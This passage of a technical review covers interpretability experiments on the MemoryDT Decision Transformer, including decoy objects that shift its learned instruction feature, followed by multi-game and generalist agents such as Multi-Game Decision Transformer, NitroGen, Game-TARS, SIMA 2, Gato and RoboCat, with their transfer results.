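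To isolate what the vectors in this cluster share, Bloom and Bailey used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction, which they named the instruction feature, accounted for about 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls regardless of position. The second accounted for about another 25%, but they found no convincing interpretation of it. For the targets, they found one direction for the view from the start and another for the view from the end of the corridor, with only slight evidence of a general "target" feature.

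### Testing the account with decoys

The network had to use the same information four steps later, when it predicted which way to turn. In the first MemoryDT post, Bloom traced this information by activation patching in the layout where the network gave left and right nearly even odds. Swapping the key in the first frame for a ball changed the difference between the scores for left and right from −0.07 to −8.3, or about 4,000 to 1 in favour of right. Patching showed that the information moved directly from the first frame's position to the current frame's position, where the network predicts the action.

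This does not show that the network uses the instruction feature in particular, so Bloom and Bailey tested that with adversarial inputs. Suppose every key adds about +1 along the instruction feature and every ball adds about −1. If the instruction is a key, adding balls at (0,5) and (4,2) brings the total to about −1, the same as for a single ball. The network should then act as if the instruction were a ball, although the key is still there and no training episode contained such a frame.

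They tried this in all four versions of the task, with a high and a zero request in each. They measured the effect as

(decoy − original) / (swapped − original)

where each term is the difference between the scores for left and right at the turn, and "swapped" means replacing the instruction itself. A value of 0 means that the decoys did nothing, and 1 means that they worked as well as a real swap. Two decoys mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.90, with a best result of 0.92. Bloom and Bailey's summary calls the decoys as effective as a real change, which is slightly generous. The measurements suggest a reason for the shortfall, since two decoys moved the token less far along the instruction feature than a real swap did.

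The effect of a single decoy was less predictable. If the effects were additive, each decoy alone would have produced about half of the change that both produced together. That happened roughly half the time, but in other cases one decoy did almost nothing. In one version of the task, a key at (0,5) alone produced 43% of the effect of both decoys, while a key at (4,2) alone produced 3%.

Decoys might also work through some other property of the added vectors. Bloom and Bailey therefore changed the instruction feature directly in the first frame's token, without adding objects, and recorded the preference for left or right at each setting. The curves closely resembled those from the decoys, and Bloom and Bailey concluded that the feature entirely explains why the decoys work. The similarity is good evidence that the feature matters, but showing that it is the entire explanation would require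 a further test that adds the decoys while holding the feature at its original value.

The decoys also worked on a variant of MemoryDT with a different kind of MLP, trained on the same data. In the variant, the effect of two decoys was closer to that of a real swap than in MemoryDT, and sometimes exceeded it. The decoys are therefore less likely to depend on an accident of one training run, although the two networks are very similar.

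### The parts without an explanation

Bloom and Bailey described how MemoryDT represents the instruction and what happens when that representation changes. They did not identify which attention heads and MLPs combine the instruction with the target layout, or show that the same mechanism operates in every version of the task. In some versions, the model's preference changed steadily as they turned the instruction feature up or down, while in others it switched abruptly, which suggests more than one mechanism.

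The network also does not fully implement the matching rule. With the key on the left, the ball on the right and a high requested return, reversing the instruction feature did not reverse the choice. This fits the patching result for that layout, where a ball instruction produced a strong preference for right but a key instruction produced no clear preference.

The role of the requested return remained the least understood. When Bloom patched activations between runs with different requested returns, patching one MLP restored 87% of the difference in preference, while patching the next restored none. Bloom found this strange enough to suspect a mistake. Bloom and Bailey later mentioned unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT sorts requested returns into distinct ranges, but left the question for future work.

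Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, doubted that the project was relevant to AI alignment because the model was "such a toy". Bloom replied that the project's relevance depends on whether small and large models follow the same principles, and whether studying small models reveals those principles. Bloom expected some insights to carry over because MemoryDT, like a language model, is a Transformer that predicts the next item in a sequence. For larger models, Bloom proposed much the same procedure, using sparse autoencoders to find the features. But Bloom expected their circuits to be more complicated and researchers to know much less about their training data. Bloom was also unsure that direct interventions would transfer, because a large model may not store each feature along its own separate direction.

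The reply is a reasonable argument for the method but a weaker reason to expect similar success elsewhere, because much of that success came from the set-up. Bloom and Bailey knew every object that could appear in the network's input, where each had its own vector. They interpreted the clusters by looking up where the agent could have been standing. A network that receives camera images has no ready-made vector for "key at (2,6)", and nobody can list all the scenes in its training data.

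### Later studies of Decision Transformers

Little causal work on Decision Transformers has followed, and most later studies rely on attention maps. The original Decision Transformer paper already included one, for which Chen and colleagues modified the network to predict returns in the Key-to-Door task. In one successful episode, the network's attention peaked near the moments when the agent picked up the key and reached the door.

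Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, used attention to explain why agents often miss the requested return. In a network trained to control a simulated four-legged body, the first layer gave most of its attention to states and very little to returns. A version with a separate attention path for returns reduced the gap between requested and achieved return by 54.9% on simulated bodies and 34.4% on Atari. Low attention may not have caused the original gap, though, because even a small weight on the return token can matter a great deal. In Bloom's first network, a drop in attention to that token was part of what stopped the agent from hitting a ball.

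In *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024) studied agents that can turn, move and attack at once in the shooting game Doom. They gave each of these actions its own token, and the attention maps then showed some heads linking a turning action to earlier ones. They did not alter the heads to test whether these links affected play, and they noted that researchers have fewer tools for Decision Transformers than for language models.

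In *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined Decision Transformers initialized with the weights of the language model GPT-2. They ablated each attention head in turn and measured how much the predicted action changed. Three of the twelve heads in the first layer had the largest effect, and all three attended mainly to the latest token, which represented the current state.

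The attention score between two token vectors is eᵢAeⱼᵀ, where A is the product of a head's query and key matrices. In these heads, the diagonal entries of A are positive and on average more than eight times as large as the other entries, which is why a token tends to match itself best. GPT-2 had this pattern before any training on actions, and fine-tuning preserved it.

Zhao and colleagues next trained a version that could adjust the weight of each head, with and without a penalty for relying on these three. The penalty lowered scores on all nine datasets of simulated running, though by less than a point on four. Starting from GPT-2 hurt performance in mazes, where the agent needs to remember where it has been. In the largest maze, the agent that started from GPT-2 took 257 steps on average, compared with 195 for an ordinary Decision Transformer. Zhao and colleagues identified which time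 step these heads draw on and when that is useful, but not a task concept comparable to MemoryDT's instruction feature.

The closest follow-up to Bloom's suggestion about sparse autoencoders, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), studied a different kind of model, Transformers that read a maze as a list of connections between squares. Earlier researchers had found the connections with linear probes but struggled to change the model's behaviour through them. The 2024 study instead trained sparse autoencoders and used decision trees to pick out the features that indicated whether a given connection was present. In one of the models, several features together encoded a single connection, so even a small maze-solver did not always represent each fact about the world with its own direction.

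## Multi-Game Decision Transformer and later game-playing agents

Chen and colleagues trained a separate Decision Transformer for each Atari game. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), Lee, Nachum and colleagues at Google trained one network on 41 Atari games and held out five others to test transfer. They wanted to know whether game-playing agents would improve with larger models and more varied data, as language models had.

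### One format for 41 games

Atari games suit this experiment because they share a screen format and a set of joystick actions. The network receives each screen as 84 × 84 grey pixels, cut into 36 square patches, and always chooses from the same 18 actions. But the same action can have very different effects. For example, "left" moves a paddle in Breakout and a submarine in Seaquest. No token identifies the game, so the network has to recognise it from the screen.

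Each time step becomes 39 tokens in this order:

(36 image patches, return-to-go, action, reward)

The network takes four steps at a time as input, or 156 tokens. Lee and colleagues reduced every reward to −1, 0 or 1 and rounded returns to whole numbers between −20 and 100, which puts games that award one point and games that award a thousand on the same scale.

The original Decision Transformer put the return-to-go before the state because the user supplied it. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer puts it after the screen so that the network can predict it. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss on returns, actions and rewards.

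The recordings came from DQN, a value-based agent, while it was learning each game, so they range from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones. Lee and colleagues used 100 million steps per game, 4.1 billion in total, without filtering them. They reasoned that bad play is more varied than good play and shows the consequences of poor decisions.

### How the network picks an expert-level return

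A network trained on mixed play will produce mixed play unless something steers it towards the better attempts. In the original method, the user did this by setting a target return, which for 41 games would mean finding 41 suitable numbers. Lee and colleagues instead have the network predict which returns are likely from the current position, and then tilt the prediction towards high ones:

P(R | expert, history) ∝ P(R | history) · exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

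The network predicts P(R | history). The exponential stands for the probability that play with return R is expert play. Lee and colleagues assumed that this probability grows exponentially with the return, rather than training a classifier to estimate it. With κ = 10, R_low = −20 and R_high = 100, every extra 12 points of return multiplies the weight by about 2.7.

Suppose the network considers three returns possible:

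| Return | Network's prediction | Weight, exp(R/12) | Probability after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 2.3 | 6% |
| 40 | 25% | 28 | 27% |
| 70 | 5% | 342 | 66% |

The constant R_low cancels out, so the table omits it. The program draws a return from the last column and adds it to the sequence, and the network then outputs an action to match. The draw is usually 70, a return to which the network gave a low but nonzero probability. It is never 100, because the network gave that return zero probability. Chen and colleagues used a similar weighting toward high returns earlier, in their shortest-path puzzle.

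The program repeats the procedure at every step, so it can raise the target when play goes well. But the tilt toward high scores does not distinguish skill from luck, so the program would still favor a gamble with a rare large payoff. Luck probably had little influence on the Atari scores, because Lee and colleagues switched off the random repetition of moves that researchers often add to these games.

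### Skill in the training games

On the scale Lee and colleagues used, 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Their largest network, with 200 million parameters, scored 126% on the 41 training games, while the recordings it learned from scored 101%. Both figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and average the rest. An average of this kind can hide complete failures, as some of the raw scores show:

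| Game | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Cloning | C51 | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 291 | 186 | 33 | 62 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 | 1,415 | 643 |
| Demon Attack | 23,768 | 7,871 | 447 | 1,202 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 | 1,070 | 20 |
| Video Pinball | 1,008 | 1,141 | 85,351 | 0 |

C51 is a value-based algorithm that learned by playing all the games itself. It beat Multi-Game Decision Transformer in 13 of the 41 games, sometimes by a huge margin. CQL, the offline value-based method from the earlier comparisons, did poorly in most games.

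The 126% score meets the easiest of the five tests of generalisation, which is performing many training tasks with one set of weights. It doesn't show that learning one game helped with another. Agents trained on a single game still scored higher, but they used value-based algorithms, so the gap in scores doesn't measure negative transfer.

"Cloning" in the table is the same Transformer without the return tokens. Multi-Game Decision Transformer beat it in 31 of the 41 games. On D4RL, training cloning on only the best attempts had closed this gap. Lee and colleagues tested such filtering on Atari by training 40-million-parameter versions of both models on the best 10% of attempts in each game. Filtering improved cloning but made Decision Transformer worse, and Decision Transformer trained on all the data still beat filtered cloning. Filtering left millions of steps per game, compared with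 50,000 in the 2021 Atari experiments, so a shortage of data is a less likely explanation here. On Atari, at least, the network seems to learn something useful from bad play.

The Transformer architecture also mattered more than it had on D4RL. Lee and colleagues gave the same return tokens to a convolutional network, an older design for processing images, and it scored lower than Transformers of comparable size. It still beat CQL running on the same kind of network, so asking for a return helped too.

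Larger Transformers did better. The 200-million-parameter version scored 126% in its single training run, while the 40-million-parameter version averaged 95% over five runs. CQL did not improve with size, which Lee and colleagues attribute to bootstrapping becoming less stable in large networks that learn many games.

"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" includes attention maps in which selected heads focus on the player's character, on enemies or on free space. The paper reports no ablation of those heads, so the maps do not show whether the network's actions depend on them.

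### Fine-tuning on five games it had never seen

Luo and colleagues treat strong performance within one game and transfer to another as separate achievements. The results described so far all concern games from the training set. To test transfer, Lee and colleagues held out Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each, using 1% of that game's recordings, or roughly 500,000 steps of mixed quality.

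Multi-Game Decision Transformer did best overall among the methods compared, and its larger versions did better than its smaller ones. Every method pretrained on the other 41 games beat a CQL agent trained from scratch.

Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned new games after fine-tuning, but it is unclear how much its pretraining helped, because Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network for comparison only with CQL. Pretrained CQL beat fresh CQL, so training on other games did help CQL. Decision Transformer also beat fresh CQL, but that lead combines the benefits of pretraining and a different method. Some of the held-out games also closely resemble games in the training set. Demon Attack and Space Invaders, for example, both involve shooting upwards at enemies. Even so, the result was more encouraging than Gato's, since Gato's earlier training did not help it learn Atari Boxing.

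Lee and colleagues did not test the network on the five games without fine-tuning, and they listed zero-shot play as an open question.

### A thousand games on video

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), which presents an agent from a team led by NVIDIA, provides the comparison that was missing for Decision Transformer. The team needed far more recordings than anyone could collect by paying players. Online videos of games are plentiful but rarely include the player's button presses. Some players, however, overlay a picture of a gamepad that lights up as they press its buttons. The team trained a network to read these pictures, with 96% accuracy for buttons and somewhat less precision for joysticks. They then hid the gamepad so that the agent couldn't copy its actions from the screen.

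NitroGen learned by behaviour cloning from 40,000 hours of gameplay across more than 1,000 games, which remained after stretches with little activity were removed. It receives a single image, with no requested return or instruction, and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions, each consisting of 16 buttons and four joystick numbers. A Transformer produces all 16 actions together by starting from random numbers and refining them in 16 rounds, rather than generating actions one token at a time as Decision Transformer does.

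Without fine-tuning, NitroGen completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten commercial games. It did about as well in games that generate new levels for every attempt as in games with fixed levels, which it might have memorised. This is evidence that it can pass the second test, which involves new objects or starting positions in a familiar task. It is little evidence of how NitroGen would do in unseen games, because Magne and colleagues had not withheld these ten games from training.

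For unseen games, they left one game out, trained NitroGen on all the others, and fine-tuned it on the missing one. They compared it with an identical network that started from scratch and received the same recordings of that game and the same amount of computation. They did this for two games:

- In a dungeon game seen from above at an angle, earlier training raised task completion by 10% on average.
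- In a 3D action role-playing game, it raised it by 25% on average. With 30 hours of recordings, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks that depend on that game's own mechanics.

The frequently quoted "up to 52%" is therefore the best of three categories in the better of two games. It is also a relative figure: if the fresh network succeeded in 25% of its combat attempts, a 52% improvement would raise that to 38%. It measures how much earlier training adds to 30 hours of practice, so it doesn't show how well NitroGen would play the game without any practice.

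Within those limits, this is good evidence of positive transfer, because the two networks differ only in their earlier training. The uneven gains also suggest that skills common in the training data transferred best. Combat and navigation work similarly in many games, and action role-playing games made up 35% of the training hours, while the dungeon game's look and mechanics were rarer in the data.

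### Unseen games without fine-tuning

ByteDance's Game-TARS and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 have attempted unseen games zero-shot. Both started as vision-language models, follow written instructions, and act through a keyboard and mouse. They can therefore use the same set of actions in a new game, although a key may do something different there.

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes training a network on about 20,000 hours of play, with more than 500 games in the full collection. In some of the later training, the team randomly reassigned the keys and stated the new controls in the prompt. The network then had to use the stated controls rather than a fixed mapping such as W for "forward".

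The team also found that a network trained by plain behaviour cloning could predict most actions by copying the previous one, because over 90% of the recorded actions were repeats. To discourage this, the team halved an action's weight in the loss with each repetition. The network's overall accuracy at predicting actions fell from 59% to 47%, but its accuracy where the action changed rose from 12% to 39%, and its success in combat tasks rose from 15% to 22%.

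The team tested Game-TARS zero-shot on four browser games that were not in its training data and compared it with at least four people who had never played them. The agent outscored these players in a jumping game and a flying game. This counts as performing a new task zero-shot, but the conditions favoured the agent. Two of the games lasted only 20 seconds, the agent's score was its best of at least five runs, and the game paused while it computed its next action.

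Game-TARS also played Doom, which was absent from its training set, although the set included other shooting games. It earned more reward than GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the four maps tested.

SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) trained it on human play in seven commercial games and three research environments, and then by reinforcement learning in the same ten. They tested it in two games that they had kept out of this training, Minecraft and ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village. SIMA 2 succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 types of Minecraft task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in two. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's.

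First-time players succeeded in about 19% of attempts at a selection of the Minecraft tasks and 32% at a selection of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team describe SIMA 2 as approaching this level but warn against a close comparison, since people failed mostly because they ran out of time and the agent mostly because it explored badly. They counted only people's first attempts because a person picks up the mechanics of a new game within two or three tasks. SIMA 2, however, needed further training to improve. In ASKA, another Gemini model set tasks for SIMA 2 and scored its attempts, and SIMA 2 then trained on the results. This removes the need for human demonstrations, but SIMA 2's later ASKA scores are no longer zero-shot.

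Minecraft is also a doubtful example of an unseen game. SIMA 2 had not been trained to play it, but Gemini had learned a great deal about it from the internet. The SIMA Team chose ASKA partly because it only came out in 2024.

### How much comes from the other games?

An agent built on a vision-language model may do well in an unseen game because it trained on other games or because the original model was already capable enough. Comparing SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 cannot show which, because they differ in both respects. The SIMA Team tested Gemini without game training, and it succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks, or 7.0% for the larger Gemini Pro. But those tasks came from the training games, so the results don't show how well the original model would do in an unseen one.

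In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the more direct comparison. They adapted 568 browser games so that a program could measure progress in them, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 518, and tested it on the other 50. The model's average progress through its tasks rose from 14.3% before this training to 31.2% afterwards. On a separate benchmark of 34 other browser games, it rose from 30.0% to 53.1%. The games paused while the model chose its actions. The scores also include partial progress, so the share of tasks it completed is lower. Still, the model improved at whole games it had never played, which is the clearest evidence here of zero-shot transfer between games.

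The choice of training games may matter more than the number of hours. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, trained a small model, Script2Play, on 150 hours of play by scripted programs in Minecraft and Roblox. It scored 12.9 zero-shot on the Doom maps, not far below the 14.5 of Game-TARS, which had more than a hundred times as much gameplay data. However, Liu and colleagues chose which skills to train partly based on the tasks in public benchmarks. Over a third of the hours were combat and shooting, so Script2Play had already trained on aiming at moving enemies, though not in Doom.

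Luo and colleagues describe a study that separated these factors by training 120 versions of an agent with different amounts of data, numbers of game worlds and model sizes. More data improved play in the training worlds, while training on more worlds improved transfer to related worlds but helped little in distant ones. Early in training, the agents learned to use the controls, which helped almost everywhere. Later learning helped only in the training worlds and similar ones. NitroGen's large gain in combat and small gain in game-specific tasks fit this pattern.

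Training on other games can also improve play in a game the agent already trains on. When the Game-TARS team added recordings of other games to a Minecraft agent's training, its success rate in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65%. This is positive transfer between training tasks, although some of the gain may have come from longer training.

None of these experiments tests a new embodiment, the fifth test, separately from other changes. A new game usually changes the character, the goal and the surroundings at once, while the gamepad or keyboard stays the same.

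By late 2026, general-purpose models had overtaken some of the specialised agents. On a Minecraft benchmark reported by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded at 82.7% of tasks, Script2Play at 69.6% and Game-TARS at 64.5%. The SIMA Team had concluded from Gemini's low scores in 2025 that a model needs explicit training to act competently in such worlds. That conclusion now looks doubtful for Minecraft, though the two tests used different tasks.

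Specialised agents still have an advantage when the game keeps running while they choose an action. Luo and colleagues report that, across four benchmarks, this condition lowered the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.1 to 17.6, but lowered that of a much smaller model trained on gameplay only from 33.9 to 29.5.

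## Gato: one network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, a single network that uses the same weights to play Atari, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Multi-Game Decision Transformer could treat 41 Atari games alike because they share a screen format and a set of joystick actions, but Gato's tasks share neither.

### How a robot's time step becomes tokens

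Gato treats each kind of data differently:

- *Text* becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- *Images* become squares of 16 × 16 pixels, in reading order. A small image-processing network turns each square directly into a vector, so image patches have no token numbers.
- *Button presses* and other whole-number values keep their own number, which is always below 1,024.
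- *Continuous values*, such as joint angles and motor commands, go into 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

The number 3 can therefore stand for a button or a word piece, and the network has to infer which from the surrounding tokens.

Motor commands already lie between −1 and 1, so the program simply cuts that range into 1,024 equal bins. Sensor readings can be much larger, so it compresses them first:

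F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(100 · 256 + 1)

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x. A reading of 0.5 becomes 0.387, which falls in bin 710, so its token is 32,710. The compression gives small readings finer resolution. A change from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the token by nine, while a change from 50 to 50.1 usually leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a robot arm has one camera with an image of 80 × 64 pixels, seven joint angles, and commands made of five numbers (four for movement and one for the gripper). One time step then looks like this:

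| Part of the time step | Tokens | Counted in the training loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 20 | No |
| Joint angles | 7 | No |
| Separator | 1 | No |
| Command | 5 | Yes |

The next time step directly follows these 33 tokens. When Gato controls the arm, it outputs the five command tokens one at a time, so each number can depend on the ones before it.

The network takes in at most 1,024 tokens, or 31 of these time steps. If the arm receives 20 commands a second, that is about a second and a half of history.

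### Training on filtered expert play

Gato's loss is the next-token loss from earlier sections with a mask added:

L(θ) = − Σₗ mₗ log p_θ(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

Here sₗ is the token at position l. The mask mₗ is 1 if that token is text or part of an action, and 0 otherwise. The network uses images and sensor readings as input but is not trained to predict them.

The full network has 1.2 billion parameters in 24 layers, which was small for a language model even in 2022. The team chose this size so it could run fast enough to control a real robot.

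Of the 604 tasks, 596 involve control: games, simulated bodies, simulated and real robot arms, and 3D worlds. The other eight are datasets of text, captioned images and questions about images. The control tasks are less varied than one might expect from their number, since 254 of them are levels of a single 3D environment, DeepMind Lab.

Most of the control recordings came from reinforcement learning agents, each trained on one task. For most simulated tasks, the team kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return. Gato therefore learned by filtered behaviour cloning, without maximising a reward and normally without return-to-go as an input.

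### Demonstrations as prompts

Gato has no token that names the task. The observation is often enough to identify it, since Breakout looks nothing like a robot arm. But some tasks use the same body in a similar scene. A simulated arm in front of a table might have to open a drawer or press a button, and the first camera image or joint reading may not show which.

The team's solution was to put part of a demonstration at the front of the sequence. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with a piece of another episode of the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode, which often shows the finished result, and the rest came from random points. At test time, the user supplies a piece of a successful attempt, and the network continues with actions that fit it.

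The prompt mainly selects one of the tasks the network has already learned. Ideally the network would also learn new tasks from the prompt, as a language model can pick up a new format from a few examples. The team could not make this work because demonstrations were too long. With the robot arm above, a 20-second demonstration would have 400 time steps and 13,200 tokens, about thirteen times as many as fit in the context. Longer contexts would have needed more memory than the team's hardware had, so they tested the network on new tasks by fine-tuning it. Learning a new robot task from the prompt alone was studied later, with the robot models of 2026.

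### Results on the training tasks

The team ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and put its average score on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the performance of the expert that supplied the recordings. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. The team reports this as 450 out of 604, but that total includes the eight text and image datasets, which have no expert score. Gato matched the expert on roughly 200 tasks, mostly in 3D worlds.

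Results varied between groups of tasks:

- On Meta-World, a set of table-top tasks for a simulated arm, Gato passed 50% on 44 of 45 tasks but 90% on only three.
- On BabyAI, a gridworld with written instructions, it scored above 80% on all but three levels.
- On the standard DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent moves simple simulated bodies, it passed 50% on 21 of 30 tasks.
- In Atari, it reached the average human score in 23 of 51 games.

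The team also trained a network of the same size on the 51 Atari games alone. It reached the human average in 44 of them, and the recordings for the other seven came from agents that played below that level. Gato, which also had to learn hundreds of other tasks, did much worse at Atari.

This could be negative transfer. Gato may also simply have had too little training and capacity for Atari, because it spent only part of its training on those games and had to fit everything into the same number of parameters. The team expected larger networks to close the gap. When they compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters, the larger ones scored higher after the same amount of training data, but the comparison covered only tasks from the training set.

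Gato was weakest at language. Its replies in conversation were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong. Three captions it produced for one photograph included a man biting a kite and a truck with a kite painted on the back.

### Four tasks that Gato had never seen

To test transfer, the team removed all data for four tasks, then fine-tuned networks on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. Before fine-tuning, one network was trained on all the remaining data, one only on data from the same domain as the new task (for example, other Atari games), and one only on text and images, while a fourth had no earlier training. The team used the 364-million-parameter version because the experiment required training several networks from scratch.

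| New task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly | Best, by a little | Close second | Worse than no earlier training |
| Apples in DeepMind Lab | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | Some benefit |
| Atari Boxing | Worse than no earlier training | Worse | Worse |

In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart back and forth to swing a hinged pole upright. Earlier training on other simulated bodies helped, and adding the remaining domains helped a little more. Training on text and images did not help, which is unsurprising because this version of the task gives the agent numbers rather than images.

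Assembly is a Meta-World task in which a simulated arm fits one part onto another. The networks ranked in the same order as on Cartpole. The network trained on everything did slightly better than the one trained on Meta-World alone for every number of demonstrations the team tried. Training on text and images hurt performance.

In the third task, set in DeepMind Lab, the agent gathers apples in a 3D world and can earn at most 19 points. Data from other DeepMind Lab levels was enough to bring the network close to 19, so data from other domains could add little. Text and images did help this time. The team suggests that the network had learned to process natural-looking pictures from the captioned photographs, which helped in a 3D world.

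Transfer was worst on Boxing, which the network with no earlier training learned better than any of the others, including the one trained on other Atari games. The team attributes this to Boxing looking very different from the rest of the data. If so, two games are not necessarily related just because they share a console and a joystick. Lee and colleagues got better results on held-out Atari games, but this does not contradict the Boxing result because they did not compare against a Decision Transformer with no earlier training.

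The absolute scores are somewhat inflated because the team tested each network repeatedly during fine-tuning, smoothed the results and reported the highest point. A user without access to the test environment could not have found that point. The comparison between the four networks is less affected, since the team scored them all this way.

### Stacking blocks on a real robot

In the robot benchmark, an arm has to stack a red object on a blue one while a green one lies nearby. The objects have awkward shapes, and five sets of three shapes are reserved for testing. Without fine-tuning, Gato stacked these unseen shapes in 50.2% of attempts, compared with 49% for a network trained only on stacking. This is the second of the five tests of generalisation, new objects in a familiar task, and training on many other tasks made little difference to Gato's performance.

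The team then changed the goal to stacking blue on green. In all the earlier robot data, real and simulated, the arm had stacked red on blue. A person recorded 500 demonstrations of the new task on the real robot, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on them, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 0.5%, or one of 200 attempts. It usually moved towards the blue object and sometimes picked it up, but almost never completed a stable stack.

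This is strong evidence that earlier training helped with the new task. Most of the help probably came from Gato's earlier training with the same arm, where it had learned to grasp, lift and place similar objects. It only needed to learn which objects to use. The experiment doesn't show that training on Atari or conversation helped. The team also included simulated demonstrations of blue-on-green stacking in the fine-tuning data, so the 500 real demonstrations were not Gato's only examples.

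The same benchmark also compared Gato with an "expert" that had never trained on the test shapes. Gato matched this expert after fine-tuning on ten episodes with those shapes, and did better with 100 to 1,000 episodes. The comparison was therefore not with the best agent one could train for those shapes.

### A generalist, or a store of specialists?

Gato's publication started an argument about how much the system had achieved. According to MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it* (2022), Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, tweeted "The game is over!", and some other researchers thought such excitement was damaging the field. Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* objected that Gato rarely did its tasks as well as other systems of the time.

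Critics also questioned what the single network added, since hundreds of expert agents, or people, first had to produce the recordings it was trained on. They compared Gato to a cloud drive containing all the experts, with a short script that opens the right one. On this view, Gato is an example of distillation (training one network to copy the behaviour of others), and its many skills don't make it better at new tasks.

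The critics also questioned whether Gato stored those skills compactly. DQN used fewer than two million parameters per Atari game, and six hundred networks of that size would have fewer parameters in total than Gato. Some of the expert agents Gato learned from may have been larger than DQN, though.

Defenders replied that the experts may not be available, because their owners won't share them or because the demonstrations came from people. They added that some experts can't run on a real robot because they learned in simulation from the exact position of every object, which the robot doesn't have. A network that copies their actions can learn to work from camera images instead. A copy can also do better than the original if the original makes random mistakes that average out over many recordings.

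They replied mainly that Gato was tiny by the standards of language models. One estimate at the time put its training cost at about $50,000, compared with more than $11 million for Google's language model PaLM. They argued that early language models had also performed worse than specialised systems on most tasks, and that a larger Gato might learn connections between tasks that the small one missed.

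Gato's results count against the strongest claims on both sides. The tasks clearly share something inside the network, even if it is only capacity and a few general-purpose features. A network trained only on Atari did much better at Atari than Gato did, and training on related tasks made Cartpole and Assembly easier to learn. Neither would happen if the network merely stored each task separately, like files on a cloud drive.

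A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A Generalist Agent: New DeepMind Publication* claimed that adding new tasks did not reduce performance on earlier ones. The Atari comparison casts doubt on this, although it doesn't show whether a larger network or longer training would eliminate the drop in performance.

The critics were right that transfer came mostly from closely related tasks, while distant ones added little or did harm. To show that a generalist is worth training, one would have to compare it with an alternative that needs less compute, such as fine-tuning the existing expert closest to the new task. The team did not publish such a comparison for the four held-out tasks. Four tasks, including a single Atari game, are also too few to estimate how often broad training helps. The team ran these tests on the 364-million-parameter network, so the results give little evidence of what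 would happen at a hundred times the size.

### What the team saw inside the network

A network that acts as a collection of specialists could behave identically to a true generalist on the training tasks, so looking inside the network might help to tell which one it is. The team published two kinds of pictures of Gato's internals.

"A Generalist Agent" includes attention maps from selected heads in Gato's first layer, drawn over the screen in Breakout and over the camera image during block stacking. The attention follows the relevant objects, such as the ball or the blocks. The maps do not show whether Gato's actions depended on those regions, and heads chosen for their clear maps may not be representative.

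For the second analysis, the team took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks and ran 128 consecutive tokens from each episode through the network. They averaged the activations at layer 12, halfway through the network, and used a standard method to plot the averages in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. Episodes of the same task formed clusters, and tasks from the same domain were near each other. Cartpole, which the network had never trained on, appeared beside another task from the same simulator.

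The clustering shows that activations differ between tasks, but they would probably differ even in a network that had learned very little. Text contains only text tokens, while Atari data consists mostly of image patches, so averaging activations over 128 tokens would separate the two by format alone. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the clustering does not depend on learning.

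The clusters also fit both sides of the dispute. One critic guessed that Gato's early layers recognise the domain from its format, and that later layers then handle each domain more or less separately. A generalist that reused the same skills everywhere would also need to represent which task it was doing, so it could produce the same clusters.

The critic proposed using probes to find which layers contain information about the task. Ablation would be a better test of the two views. Researchers would remove components that matter for one task and measure the effect on others. Damage to only one domain would favour separate specialists, while damage to grasping in several simulators would favour shared skills. Bloom could run such experiments on MemoryDT, but outside researchers could not run them on Gato because DeepMind did not release its weights.

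### RoboCat: the same architecture with more robot data

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023) applied Gato's architecture only to robot manipulation. The model has 1.2 billion parameters, as many as Gato, and was trained on 240 tasks, such as stacking, lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs. The data came from two types of robot arm, both real and simulated, with different sensors and commands.

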